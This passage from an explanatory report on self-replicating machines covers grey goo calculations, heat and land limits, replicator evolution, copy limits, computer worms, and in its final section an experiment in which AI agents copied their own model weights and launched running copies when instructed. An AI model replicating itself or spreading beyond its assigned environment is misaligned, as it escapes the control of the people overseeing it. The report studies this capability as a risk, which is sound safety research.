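where ln is the natural logarithm. The final mass here is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the logarithm of that number is about 76. At 100 seconds per copy, a single machine's descendants would therefore consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts copying, like those on the beach, the population needs 109 doublings and takes about three hours.

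Because of the logarithm, the size of the release hardly affects the total time. Releasing a kilogram of these machines instead of a single machine would shorten it by only about an hour. The replication time matters much more, because doubling it doubles the total time. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and at 15 minutes each, 109 doublings would take 27 hours. But copying speed alone is a poor guide to how far a population will grow. Bacteria have not consumed the biosphere, and Freitas points out that they can digest only some kinds of food and need the right temperature and acidity.

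### Wind, sulphur and regrowth

Freitas and Merkle point out that, to keep growing exponentially, replicators need material, energy, room, instructions, somewhere to put their waste, and freedom from predators and early breakdown. If any of these is lacking, growth slows or stops.

Room to spread is the easiest to calculate. Freitas assumed that microscopic flying machines would move at about the speed of the wind, 10 metres per second. The shortest time in which they could cover the Earth is roughly

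*spreading time = √(Earth's surface area ÷ number of release sites) ÷ speed*

An accident in one laboratory would take about a month to affect the whole world, however fast the machines copied themselves. Starting from 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut that to six hours, and starting from a million would cut it to 40 minutes. To come close to the two-hour figure, somebody would first have to plant machines at about 90,000 sites. This supports Phoenix and Drexler's view that the worst outcomes would be deliberate.

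Scarce elements could also slow the machines down. The molecular machine parts that Freitas examined contain between 4 and 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which he took as typical of living things, contains only 0.2 per cent. A machine made of such parts might need up to 41 times as long to collect enough sulphur for a copy, so a copying time of two hours could increase to three and a half days. This limit offers little reassurance, because Freitas regarded those designs as primitive, and a builder might find one that needs less sulphur.

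A machine could also avoid the problem of processing varied materials by consuming only one. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple machines that use a uniform material such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Vehicles would carry them from road to road. By his estimate, the world's asphalt weighs less than 1 per cent as much as its living things, so such machines would wreck transport long before they did much direct harm to ecosystems.

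Living things also grow back, and Freitas estimated that the biosphere could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of its mass each year, partly because plants might grow faster as carbon dioxide built up in the air. Machines that consumed biomass more slowly than this might never reduce the total. But regrowth is limited, so a population of machines that grew exponentially would eventually outpace it unless something else kept the population small. Regrowth also would not protect a particular forest or species, because new plants in Canada would not replace a frog species found only in Borneo.

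### The heat limit

Freitas found that waste heat sets a tighter limit on how fast the machines can replicate. Chemical work gives off heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If the machines work too fast, they warm the whole planet. This warming makes them easier to detect and could eventually burn the material they consume.

Drexler estimated that building things from carbon-rich material gives off about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of product, unless the designer takes special care to save energy. Freitas considered the last doubling, when the machines have consumed half the biosphere and are consuming the other half. His result corresponds to 100 MJ for each of the biosphere's 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total.

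He then asked how fast the Earth could shed this heat. A warm body radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, T. For the Earth, which Freitas treated as an almost black ball without greenhouse gases, this gives

*power radiated = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts*

with T in kelvins. At 281 kelvins, or 8°C, the result matches the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts arriving as sunlight. At 285 kelvins the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. If the machines are to warm the planet by no more than four degrees, that extra 10¹⁶ watts is all the heat they can give off. Releasing 5 × 10²³ joules at that rate takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Freitas chose four degrees because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately.

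The 20-month figure is the best-known result of his paper, but it covers only the last doubling. The doubling before it gives off half as much heat and so takes half as long, the one before that takes a quarter as long, and so on. The whole heat-limited period would last about 40 months.

The heat estimate, however, looks far too high. Drexler's 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished machine, not to each kilogram of biomass consumed. By Freitas's figures, the machines can never weigh more than 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, and the last doubling makes only half of that. It would therefore release about 6 × 10²² joules, which cuts the last doubling to about ten weeks and the whole heat-limited period to about twenty. The lower figure also fits the energy supply better. Freitas calculated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, so machines that consumed half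 of it could hardly give off five times as much.

These times are all proportional to the amount of living matter, which is uncertain. If living things contain half as much carbon as Freitas assumed, the twenty-week estimate falls to ten. A more realistic figure for how well the Earth radiates heat would add about 40 per cent to the times. The heat limit stretches ecophagy from hours to months only if the machines waste as much energy as Drexler's figure implies and somehow keep the warming to four degrees.

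### How much warning people would have

Freitas examined several kinds of ecophagy and concluded that vigilant monitoring would reveal each one early enough for people to defend themselves. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an online discussion list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) welcomed the numbers but found this conclusion much less convincing.

Finney called the 20-month scenario absurd, since it applies only to machines that keep cool to avoid attention. People would notice the destruction of New York whatever the average temperature. This objection partly supports Freitas, because people could detect the machines without measuring temperature. But machines with no reason to hide could run much hotter. Their practical limit might be the boiling point of water, above which they could no longer use chemistry in solution. At that temperature, Freitas's formula gives about two weeks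 for the last doubling, and the lower heat estimate gives less than two days.

Finney also thought Freitas had underrated the machines' efficiency. Plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, less than Freitas's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines warm the Earth to 300 kelvins, and their last 17 doublings take seven months. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ per kilogram those doublings would take about three weeks. Drexler believed that 0.1 MJ per kilogram was possible in theory. Then, even on Freitas's generous estimate of the heat, the last doubling would take about 14 hours with only four degrees of warming, and the heat limit would hardly matter.

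Freitas had anticipated some of this. He knew of no design that could reach 0.1 MJ, and he expected a machine that could digest everything from oak to beetles to be complicated and wasteful. That seems reasonable for early machines. But he said his conclusion covered every scenario he had examined, and Finney was right that the conclusion depends on the builders being less skilled than evolution.

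Average temperature is a poor warning sign because it responds so late. In the seven-month example, the machines already weigh 50 million tonnes when heat begins to slow them down. Freitas therefore recommended looking for small hot spots, by satellite on land and with instruments in the deep sea. He calculated that seabed machines feeding on frozen methane would measurably change the water temperature once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, a tiny fraction of what they could consume. This is his strongest case for early detection, but it depends on someone having already installed the instruments and monitoring them.

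Defence is harder to judge, since nobody has built either the attackers or the defenders. Freitas gave a simple condition under which defensive machines that do not copy themselves could hold a population of replicators steady:

*defenders' mass ≥ replicators' mass × (time to find and disable one replicator ÷ replication time)*

If a defender takes ten seconds to find and disable a machine that copies itself every 100 seconds, the defenders need to weigh only a tenth as much as the replicators. If they arrive ten doublings late, or about 17 minutes, they need to weigh about 100 times as much as the replicators did when the alarm sounded. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the defenders respond and how long each search takes, which could be longer when the replicators are rare.

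Freitas argued that defensive machines would still have the advantage, because people could build them beforehand, they would not have to spend effort on copying themselves, and it is generally easier to break a complicated machine than to make one. Finney noted that people usually argue the opposite about grey goo, that the attacker has the advantage because it can destroy anything, while a defender has to save the forest as it removes the machines.

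The monitoring that Freitas described is also very ambitious. Inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would take about 10²¹ microscopic robots. They would occupy only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts of power, but they would have to enter and leave about 3 × 10²⁶ living cells a year without harming them. Finney observed that this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the machines it was meant to catch could not match the efficiency of a green plant. If those machines were built first, there would be no such system to stop them.

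### Dust that copies itself

Freitas's "gray dust" scenario avoids the heat limit almost entirely. In it, tiny machines float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. He acknowledged that such machines would be very difficult to design, because they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Carbon is the scarcest of these in the air, and the machines would get it from carbon dioxide.

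Each machine would be a sphere with a radius of 275 billionths of a metre. Most of it would be a graphite shield, because ultraviolet light would soon destroy a smaller one. The machine would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Freitas calculated that the descendants of one machine could block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days, if they could spread without delay. Growth would then slow sharply, because machines in the shade would have no power. By that point they would have used only about 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the atmosphere.

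If people first noticed the dust when the sky had dimmed by 1 per cent, they would have about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Freitas suggested that sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would give about 14 hours. His two-day figure ignores the wind, however. Machines released in one place would darken that region first and take weeks to spread around the world.

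Freitas's proposed defence was to launch 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites. The robots would carry fine mesh up through the dust, then sieve the air on the way down. One pass through the whole atmosphere would take about 24 hours, which is longer than the warning time even in the best case. Freitas answered that the robots could catch up after the sky went dark, since the dust would no longer be growing exponentially by then.

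Two days after his first message, Finney wrote that the net did not look promising and that people had better hope nobody could build the dust. The defenders would have to clear the air, every surface on the ground and the lungs of animals. If they missed any machines, they would have to start again. Freitas had partly considered this problem and proposed quarantining birds and insects that passed through the net.

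Switching off airborne machines that block sunlight would not immediately restore the light. Freitas calculated that a machine this small would take 16 years to sink ten kilometres through still air. Rain and moving air would change that figure, but the inactive machines would still need cleaning up. An off-switch, such as the termination dates the Foresight Institute recommended, can stop a population from growing without undoing the damage already done.

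### Growth that owners want

The machines discussed so far work against everybody's wishes, but people could also choose to let self-copying machines multiply because they wanted the products, as the firm on the beach wanted magnesium. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, describes how artificial intelligence might direct robots that build factories, which build more robots. In this scenario, a whole collection of factories would copy itself, rather than a single robot making another from scratch.

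*The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that the number of robots might at first double in about a year, though elsewhere it says a few years. It expects the doubling time to fall to days or weeks as robots become cheaper to make. This later estimate rests mainly on animals, since fruit-fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator, so machines might be faster still. Machines might also be slower, and the note says that growth could stall if a single essential type of machine failed to become cheaper.

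Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He took official US tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumed that AI-controlled machines could replace all human workers, then calculated how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if only half were reinvested. The calculation requires one very large advance, AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, but no other new inventions.

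Actual robot production is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot. Output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025, and the supply of precision gear parts would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. These figures come from factories that people run and supply, so they can't be used to test a forecast about factories without workers.

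### Waste heat from a growing industry

Industry that people want gives off heat, just as an uncontrolled swarm of machines would. The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat people produced would be comparable to the Sun's within two centuries. Balbi and Lingam (2024) worked out the consequences for a planet like ours in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. At present, human energy use adds only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have put into the atmosphere.

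Their model gives the warming as

*warming = T × [(1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼ − 1]*

where T is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvins. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. The table applies the formula to repeated doublings of energy use, assuming that the energy comes from fuels or nuclear power.

| Doublings of energy use | Power used (watts) | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat alone |
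|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 4% | 3°C |
| 9 | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 9% | 6°C |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 68% | 40°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about six degrees could cause a global collapse in biodiversity. They estimate that the planet might begin to lose its water at about 42 degrees, only three or four doublings later.

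Nine doublings would take more than 300 years at the average growth rate since the Industrial Revolution, about 2 per cent a year, but only nine years at one doubling a year. Binder expects a slower start because there would be few robots at first. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, nine doublings would take about 13 years.

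Energy use might grow more slowly than output if machines became more efficient, but this would delay the warming only briefly. If every product took half as much energy to make, the industry would reach the same temperature after just one more doubling of output. The temperatures are rough estimates because Balbi and Lingam use a very simple climate model. They think it probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out any other changes to the atmosphere.

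Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years if energy demand grew by 15 per cent a year. They take that rate from data centres and similar computing but apply it to all human energy use, starting immediately. By their figures, AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. They also acknowledge that rising energy prices could slow the growth. Their conclusion that people should collect solar power in space would suit the space company Blue Origin, where Smith works. Their basic point, that growing energy use adds heat to the Earth's surface, does not depend on the forecast.

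Solar power helps somewhat, because it uses energy that was already reaching the Earth, but panels still add heat if they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly efficient black panels would cause about 30 per cent as much warming as fuels supplying the same power, so the machines could double fewer than two more times before causing the same warming. Real panels are less efficient and add more heat for the same power. In the same model, a black panel that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would add one and a half times as much heat as it supplied in power.

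### Land, mines and waste

Solar panels also need space. If no sunlight were lost in the atmosphere, panels that are 20% efficient would produce about 68 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and over the whole Earth. If energy use doubled six times from today's level, supplying it would require about 19 million square kilometres of panels, or an eighth of the world's land. Nine doublings would require nearly all the land. In a simulation by Nachtrieb and Smith, panels cover the land by about 2100.

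Land would therefore become scarce at about the same point as waste heat became dangerous, and wildlife would suffer well before that. Owners could put solar panels at sea, but the panels would shade the water, as the firm's machines shaded the seagrass. Forethought expects energy to limit robot numbers before raw materials do. It calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, more than 10,000 for every person alive, but does not say where wild plants and animals would live.

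Binder is not worried about minerals running short. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow the economy. He gives this as a reason to expect fast growth, but it would be bad for the places being mined. If high costs do not discourage mining, the machines can keep digging poorer and poorer ore. Halving the share of copper in the rock doubles the amount they have to crush for each tonne of copper and roughly doubles the waste. If copper production doubled six times and the ore were half as rich, they would have to move 128 times as much rock each year.

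*The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) gives some historical support for this concern. It describes how fossil fuels replaced human and animal labour and increased material use and waste by orders of magnitude. It also argues that greater efficiency and a switch to renewable energy often fail to reduce the total burden on ecosystems. Robots would replace much of the remaining labour. The comparison gives no figure for the damage, which would depend on what the machines mined, where they put the waste and how much material they recycled.

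Fossil fuels could do harm much sooner. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several times over, but coal and gas could support growth for far longer. He thinks their effect on the climate would limit growth before their supply did. He estimates that an economy that didn't burn them would still grow, but would take closer to two years than one to double. The owners would therefore have to accept slower growth to avoid the most immediate damage, and somebody would have to force them if they refused.

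### Stopping what nobody wants and what somebody does

Grey goo and a self-expanding industry could warm the planet by the same amount, but an alarm would be useful only for grey goo. If a satellite picture showed an unexplained hot forest, people would learn something they urgently needed to know, and almost everybody would want to act on it, but they would still need a defence that worked. An industry's hot spot would be at a known site, and the owners would already know that it was growing because they had planned it. They could stop it by ordering the factories to make something else or to shut down.

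Monitoring would still help to show how much damage the industry was doing and who was causing it, but it would not make anybody stop. People continue to burn coal even though they have measured the warming effect of greenhouse gases far more precisely than Freitas could estimate the effect of his hypothetical machines.

Binder argues that a decision to stop would be hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the machines. He concludes that "someone would say yes" because the reward for breaking the agreement would be enormous.

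This argument about incentives is strong, but a lasting ban may be more achievable than it implies. A growing industry needs large sites, mines and power lines, which inspectors can find far more easily than microscopic machines. Countries could also limit growth without banning the robots, for example by capping total energy use or the area of land that each country may build on. A cap would be easier to accept than a ban because each country could keep the machines it already had, though countries would still have to agree on how to divide the cap between them.

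Governments would also have to agree quickly. If they spent five years negotiating a limit, industry growing by 2 per cent a year would end up about a tenth larger, while industry doubling every year would end up 32 times larger. A limit that looked generous at the start might then be impossible to meet without dismantling most of the factories. Countries that expect such growth would do better to agree on the limit before the growth begins, when nobody has yet built the factories or come to depend on them.

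Responsibility is easier to assign for an industry than for grey goo. Owners who keep approving new factories cannot claim to have lost control. They may claim that stopping would have made no difference because a competitor would have replaced them. Each of the 64 buyers of the firm's machines could say much the same about the seagrass, but that did not excuse them.

The beach case involved both problems in turn. The firm could stop the machines simply by deciding to until they left the home shore, but after that someone had to find them first.

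## Whether copies stay true to the original design

The firm on the beach could predict what its 4,096th machine would do because every copy was exact. If copying sometimes introduced errors, and the altered machines that spread best became more common, the firm would have chosen only the original design. Later machines might copy themselves faster, collect different materials or fail to respond to a recall signal, even though no engineer had designed them to.

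### What evolution requires

Freitas and Merkle give three conditions for replicators to evolve: the replicators have to multiply, their copies have to resemble them, and the resemblance has to be imperfect. If some of the inherited differences affect how long a machine lasts or how many copies it makes, natural selection will follow. A manufactured replicator multiplies by definition, and its copies resemble it because they receive its description. Whether it can evolve therefore depends on how often the copying goes wrong and whether the altered machines still work.

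Von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to evolve. In his scheme, a machine built from a miscopied description passes the mistake on to its own copies. If the mistake is in the instructions for the constructor, copier or controller, the next machine usually cannot copy itself. But a mistake in the instructions for an additional device does not affect copying. For a machine on the beach, that device might be a tank for storing magnesium or a switch that stops the machine. Some of the parts people care about most can therefore change without preventing replication.

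### One error in a trillion copies

Suppose that one copy in 10¹² contains an uncorrected error. After fifty rounds of doubling, there are about 10¹⁵ machines, and about a thousand copying errors have occurred. The number of altered machines is also about a thousand if none of them can copy itself, but more than 25,000 if they all copy themselves as well as the others do, because the earliest have had several rounds to multiply. The firm's population is far too small for this to matter. At the same error rate, the chance of even one error in its 4,095 copies is about four in a billion.

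One error in 10¹² copies is a demanding standard, however, because copying a machine involves copying many bits. Ellery and Eiben report that space systems routinely keep errors down to one bit in a billion. Human cells make about one error for every 100 million letters of DNA. If the firm's machine had a billion-bit description, the space-system rate would still cause an average of one error per copy. After twelve rounds, the average machine would carry six errors, assuming that the altered machines still worked. At one error in 10¹⁵ bits, which Ellery and Eiben consider desirable, the chance of any error in the firm's whole population would be only 0.4 per cent.

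Engineers can reach such rates by storing extra information. If a machine keeps three copies of its description and uses the majority value for each bit, an error survives only when two copies are wrong in the same place. With one error per billion bits in each copy, and assuming the errors are independent, about one machine in 300 million would be altered. Ellery and Eiben point out that codes with a few check bits are more efficient than extra copies. A Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven. Engineers can layer such codes to reach almost any error rate, though this takes more memory.

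Freitas and Merkle also suggest a checksum, a number the machine calculates from its entire description. If the number is wrong, construction stops, or the new machine destroys itself.

None of these methods detects a fault outside the description. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix's example of a badly made robot arm that builds other arms with the same fault, even though the plans are correct. They also quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Inspecting the finished parts would help, unless the faulty arm had also made the measuring instrument.

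### Why most altered machines would fail

In *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems*, a paper from a 1987 workshop on artificial life, Drexler argued that designed machines are poor candidates for evolution. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces his summary. A system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates small, uncoordinated changes, sometimes benefits from them, and remains competitive after each one. Organisms must meet these conditions, but designed machines need not, because an engineer can change many parts at once and go through intermediate designs that would not work if built.

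Foresight Institute's short reply *Organic vs machine evolution* gives the example of replacing a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one, which also requires changing the fittings, valves and supports. An engineer would change them all together, but random errors would have to produce every change in the same machine. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that building a nanomachine replicator able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

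The reply also points out a weakness in this argument, which is that errors occur in the description, not in the pipe. If the description gives the pipe's diameter once and works out the other sizes from it, a single changed bit can resize everything correctly. Engineers often write designs this way because they are easier to revise. Von Neumann likewise preferred a description that listed the steps of construction, like a recipe, and Freitas and Merkle infer that a blueprint of the finished parts would be less likely to evolve. So a machine's brittleness depends partly on how its designers write its description.

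One of Futurismic's readers objected that people judge machines by a stricter standard than organisms. We say that an organism tolerates a change if it survives and reproduces, but we call a machine broken if it does its job badly. If an error left the firm's self-replicating machine unable to store magnesium, the firm would call it defective, but the machine might copy itself faster than the others because it would no longer have to build a tank.

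Engineers may also want their machines to be less brittle. Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Mechanics*, describe engineered systems as notoriously fragile when something unexpected happens, and look for design principles that would make them as flexible as living things. A machine that has to work alone on the seabed needs that flexibility, so its builders have a practical reason to give up some of the protection Drexler described.

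Even so, a successful variant needs time to spread. Suppose the first error occurs when there are 10¹² machines, and the altered machine and its descendants happen to make two copies in every round while the others make one. Ten rounds later, the population will have reached about 10¹⁵, but only about 59,000 machines will be of the new type. If the population then stays the same size for decades, with new machines replacing worn-out ones, the faster type can keep increasing its share. Evolution is therefore a greater danger in a population that lasts than in one that grows quickly and soon runs out of material.

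### Programs and robots that do evolve

Self-copying programs have already evolved. *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence* (2021) credits Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray created, as the first system in which such programs evolved meaningfully and became more complex. Nobody chose which programs would reproduce. In such simulations, some programs become parasites, which use a neighbour's instructions to copy themselves. A physical counterpart would be a machine that took finished motors from its neighbours instead of making its own.

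Not every self-copying program can evolve, however. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) studied 170 self-replicating programs in a similar simulation called Avida. Ellery and Eiben cite this work as evidence that replication does not guarantee evolution, because every possible change to a program may stop it from copying itself. They suggest that engineers might be able to make all mutations fatal to a physical replicator too.

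Some engineers want copies to differ from the original design, as Eiben and colleagues do with their evolving robots. In EvoSphere, an earlier plan of Eiben's, a "birth clinic" would build the robots, they would learn to use their bodies in a nursery, and only those that then performed well could reproduce.

These examples show that designed things can evolve when their designers want them to. They are weaker evidence that a machine built to collect magnesium would evolve by accident, because Ray and Eiben set out to create the variation that a careful manufacturer would try to remove.

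### Ellery's limit on copying

Designers can also limit how many times a machine copies itself. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposed a way to do this for machines that would build industry on the Moon or explore the galaxy. People could withhold salt from a machine on the Moon, but they could not cut off supplies to a probe in another star system, so it has to carry its own limit. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes Ellery as unconvinced that grey goo is realistic, but he wanted to show that engineers were working on the problem.

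His model is the human cell. Its chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which shorten each time the cell divides. After about fifty divisions, known as the Hayflick limit, the cell stops dividing.

Ellery's machine would store its description in small magnetic rings, each holding one bit, with a tail of blank rings attached. Before copying itself, the machine would remove one ring from its own tail, and it would then give the new machine a tail of the same shortened length. A machine with no tail left could not copy itself. Ellery thinks physically removing a ring is more reliable than reducing a number in software.

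The length of the tail sets the largest possible population. If each machine makes two copies per generation, the population triples each time, so thirteen rings allow about 1.6 million machines. If each makes one copy, a similar population takes twenty or twenty-one rings. On the beach, where each machine made one copy per generation, a tail of eleven rings would have stopped the population at 2,048. The home shore had room for that many, so the neighbouring country would have kept its seagrass.

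### If the limit itself is miscopied

Some errors in the tail would do little harm. A machine with one ring too few would stop early, and a machine with one too many would allow one extra round of copying. It would be more serious if a machine stopped removing rings.

Ellery found a weak point of this kind in his own design. To make two copies with tails of equal length, a machine needs an additional counter, and if that counter fails, the machine may go on copying itself without limit. He compares this to cancer, in which cells often switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres. As a last resort, he would store a computer virus in each machine. If a machine began a third copy in one generation, the virus would reset its neural networks so that they could only output their own settings. For this safeguard to work, each machine must also copy the virus correctly.

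Suppose one copy in a million has a counter that never stops it. A population limited to 1.6 million would then have about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one such machine. After the limit had stopped all the others, that machine and its descendants would keep copying without competitors. With each making one copy per round, they would number more than a million after twenty rounds. For the design to be safe, the failure rate has to be far lower than one in the total number of copies. At one failure in a billion copies, the chance would fall to about 0.16 per cent. A small population is easier to protect, since the 2,048 machines on the beach would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of a failure even at one in a million.

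Ellery and Eiben had already suggested storing several copies of the instructions for such a limit and using the version that most of them share. They also noticed that error correction keeps the limit intact but is reliable only while the limit keeps the population small. They concede that their measures may slow evolution without stopping it.

Natural selection would favour machines that escaped any control on copying, but some controls are much harder to escape than others. A single fault can disable a counter that limits copying. A machine that depends on an ingredient it cannot find would have to develop a way to make that ingredient or do without it, which could take many coordinated changes. The brittleness that Drexler described helps the designer here. A machine that receives its instructions by broadcast is safer still, because it has no complete description to miscopy.

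### Who answers for an altered machine

If copies are exact, one can easily argue that the machines only extend what people do, because the thousandth machine does what the maker chose for the first. If copies vary, the maker might call a harmful error a coincidence, which on Hart and Honoré's account can break the chain of causation. Any particular error may well be a coincidence, but a maker who knows that errors occur about once in 10¹² copies and allows 10¹⁵ copies should expect about a thousand errors, and can't call it a coincidence that some occurred.

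Variation between copies gives more support to the view that replication is a distinct kind of hazard. As with machines that learn, the licensing authority could not judge later generations by testing the first. An off-switch that worked at release might be missing from the later machines that most need to be shut down.

People who place responsibility in the design of the process can accept either answer, since somebody chooses the error rate, the form of the description and the length of the tail before the release. But variation makes the designers' duty more demanding, because they would have to show both that the machine has an off-switch and that the switch will survive thousands of rounds of copying.

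Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had audited a replicator's design against the mutations it was likely to undergo. Engineers could begin such an audit in a simulation by changing one random bit of the description at a time and checking whether the altered machine could still copy itself. If none of three million changes left a machine that could copy itself, the engineers could be fairly confident that fewer than one change in a million would. The thousand errors in a population of 10¹⁵ would then be unlikely to produce even one working variant.

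A simulation might overlook faults like Phoenix's badly made arm. To find them, engineers would have to run real machines at a closed site for many generations, deliberately raise the error rate, and measure the parts of every copy. They would learn whether altered machines died out or spread, and whether the off-switch still worked in those that spread. Nobody has yet built a machine that could be tested this way.

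## What computer worms and self-copying AI show

Engineers cannot yet study a population of self-replicating machines, but they have decades of experience with computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anybody's help. Each copy carries the complete program, as a free-range replicator would carry a complete description of itself, and can make more copies. Worms therefore show what can happen when somebody releases something that multiplies and then wants to stop it.

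### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. He had discovered several security weaknesses in computers on the internet, which then mainly linked universities, government offices and military sites. According to the appeals court that later upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security was. To do so, he chose a worm meant to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

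Morris tried to limit each computer to one copy, because several would slow the computer down and reveal the worm. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there, and if so, it usually did not add another. But Morris realised that other programmers could protect their computers by making them always report that they had a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. Restarting a computer erased the worm, and he expected restarts, which typically happened every week or two, to clear away any extra copies.

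This rule slowed the growth but did not cap it. Once every computer on a network has the worm, every check finds an existing copy, but each copy still makes a new one at every seventh check. If each copy made seven checks an hour, the number of copies would double every hour, reaching an average of 64 per computer after six hours. Restarts could not remove copies that fast. If computers restarted every ten days on average, the number of copies would have stayed level only if each made no more than about seven checks in ten days. A worm that slow would have taken weeks to cross the internet.

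Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell. It reinfected computers much faster than he had expected, and many across the country crashed or stopped responding. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and keep it from coming back. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

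The worm did not destroy files, but universities, military sites and medical research centres had to spend time removing it. The court put the cost at from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, was a rough guess.

Morris wrote and released the worm, and it followed his code, so existing ideas of responsibility were enough to establish whose fault it was. He had foreseen that copies could overcrowd machines and tried to prevent it, but he still lost control within hours. This supports the worry that good intentions and some care are not enough once copying needs no human help.

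The design of the process was also at fault, as the third view would predict. Morris had weakened his own limit so that other people could not use it against the worm. He could have discovered the problem by running the worm on a few dozen computers with no outside connection. His only means of recall was a message sent over the network the worm was clogging. Anyone who builds a recall signal for physical machines should make sure the machines cannot block it, even by accident.

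People got rid of the worm, mostly within days, by working out how it spread and fixing the weaknesses it used. A surviving copy could not then rebuild the population, because it could not infect the repaired computers. The two countries in the beach case have no similar remedy, since they cannot alter seawater to stop the machines from using it.

### Mirai and the work of adapting

Later worms had more harmful purposes. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) describes Mirai, which criminals used to hijack internet-connected cameras, routers and similar devices and form a botnet, a network of hijacked machines they could direct together. In 2016 they used it to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. The damage went well beyond that target, because the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites. Many people in the United States and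 Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites.

Mirai could copy itself to many kinds of device without human labour, but people had to prepare it for each new kind of processor. Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that the new possibility with artificial intelligence (AI) is that it could do this work itself. A program that could work out unfamiliar devices would not need people to adapt it.

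### Models told to copy themselves

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. To copy itself, a system has to copy these weights and the software around them, then start the copy on a computer with enough memory. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, could do this.

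Researchers connected two AI models, Qwen and Llama, to software that let them type commands into a computer and read the results. They started each model in the folder containing its own files and told it to make a running copy of itself on the same device. They gave it no further help. A trial succeeded only if it ended with a separate, running copy that could do everything the original could. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither model refused in any trial.

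The task was not trivial, and some trials took more than 30 steps. In three of Llama's trials, the system did not find a way to make a copy, in some cases because it missed the step of starting a second model. One failed trial ended when the system shut down the server its own model was running on.

However, the setting was very permissive. The systems had full use of the command line, no security to get past, and a computer with eight powerful processors, enough to run two models at once. The systems only had to copy the files and start them, because people had supplied everything else. In earlier trials the team got a system to copy itself to a second computer, but they had connected and equipped that computer for the purpose too.

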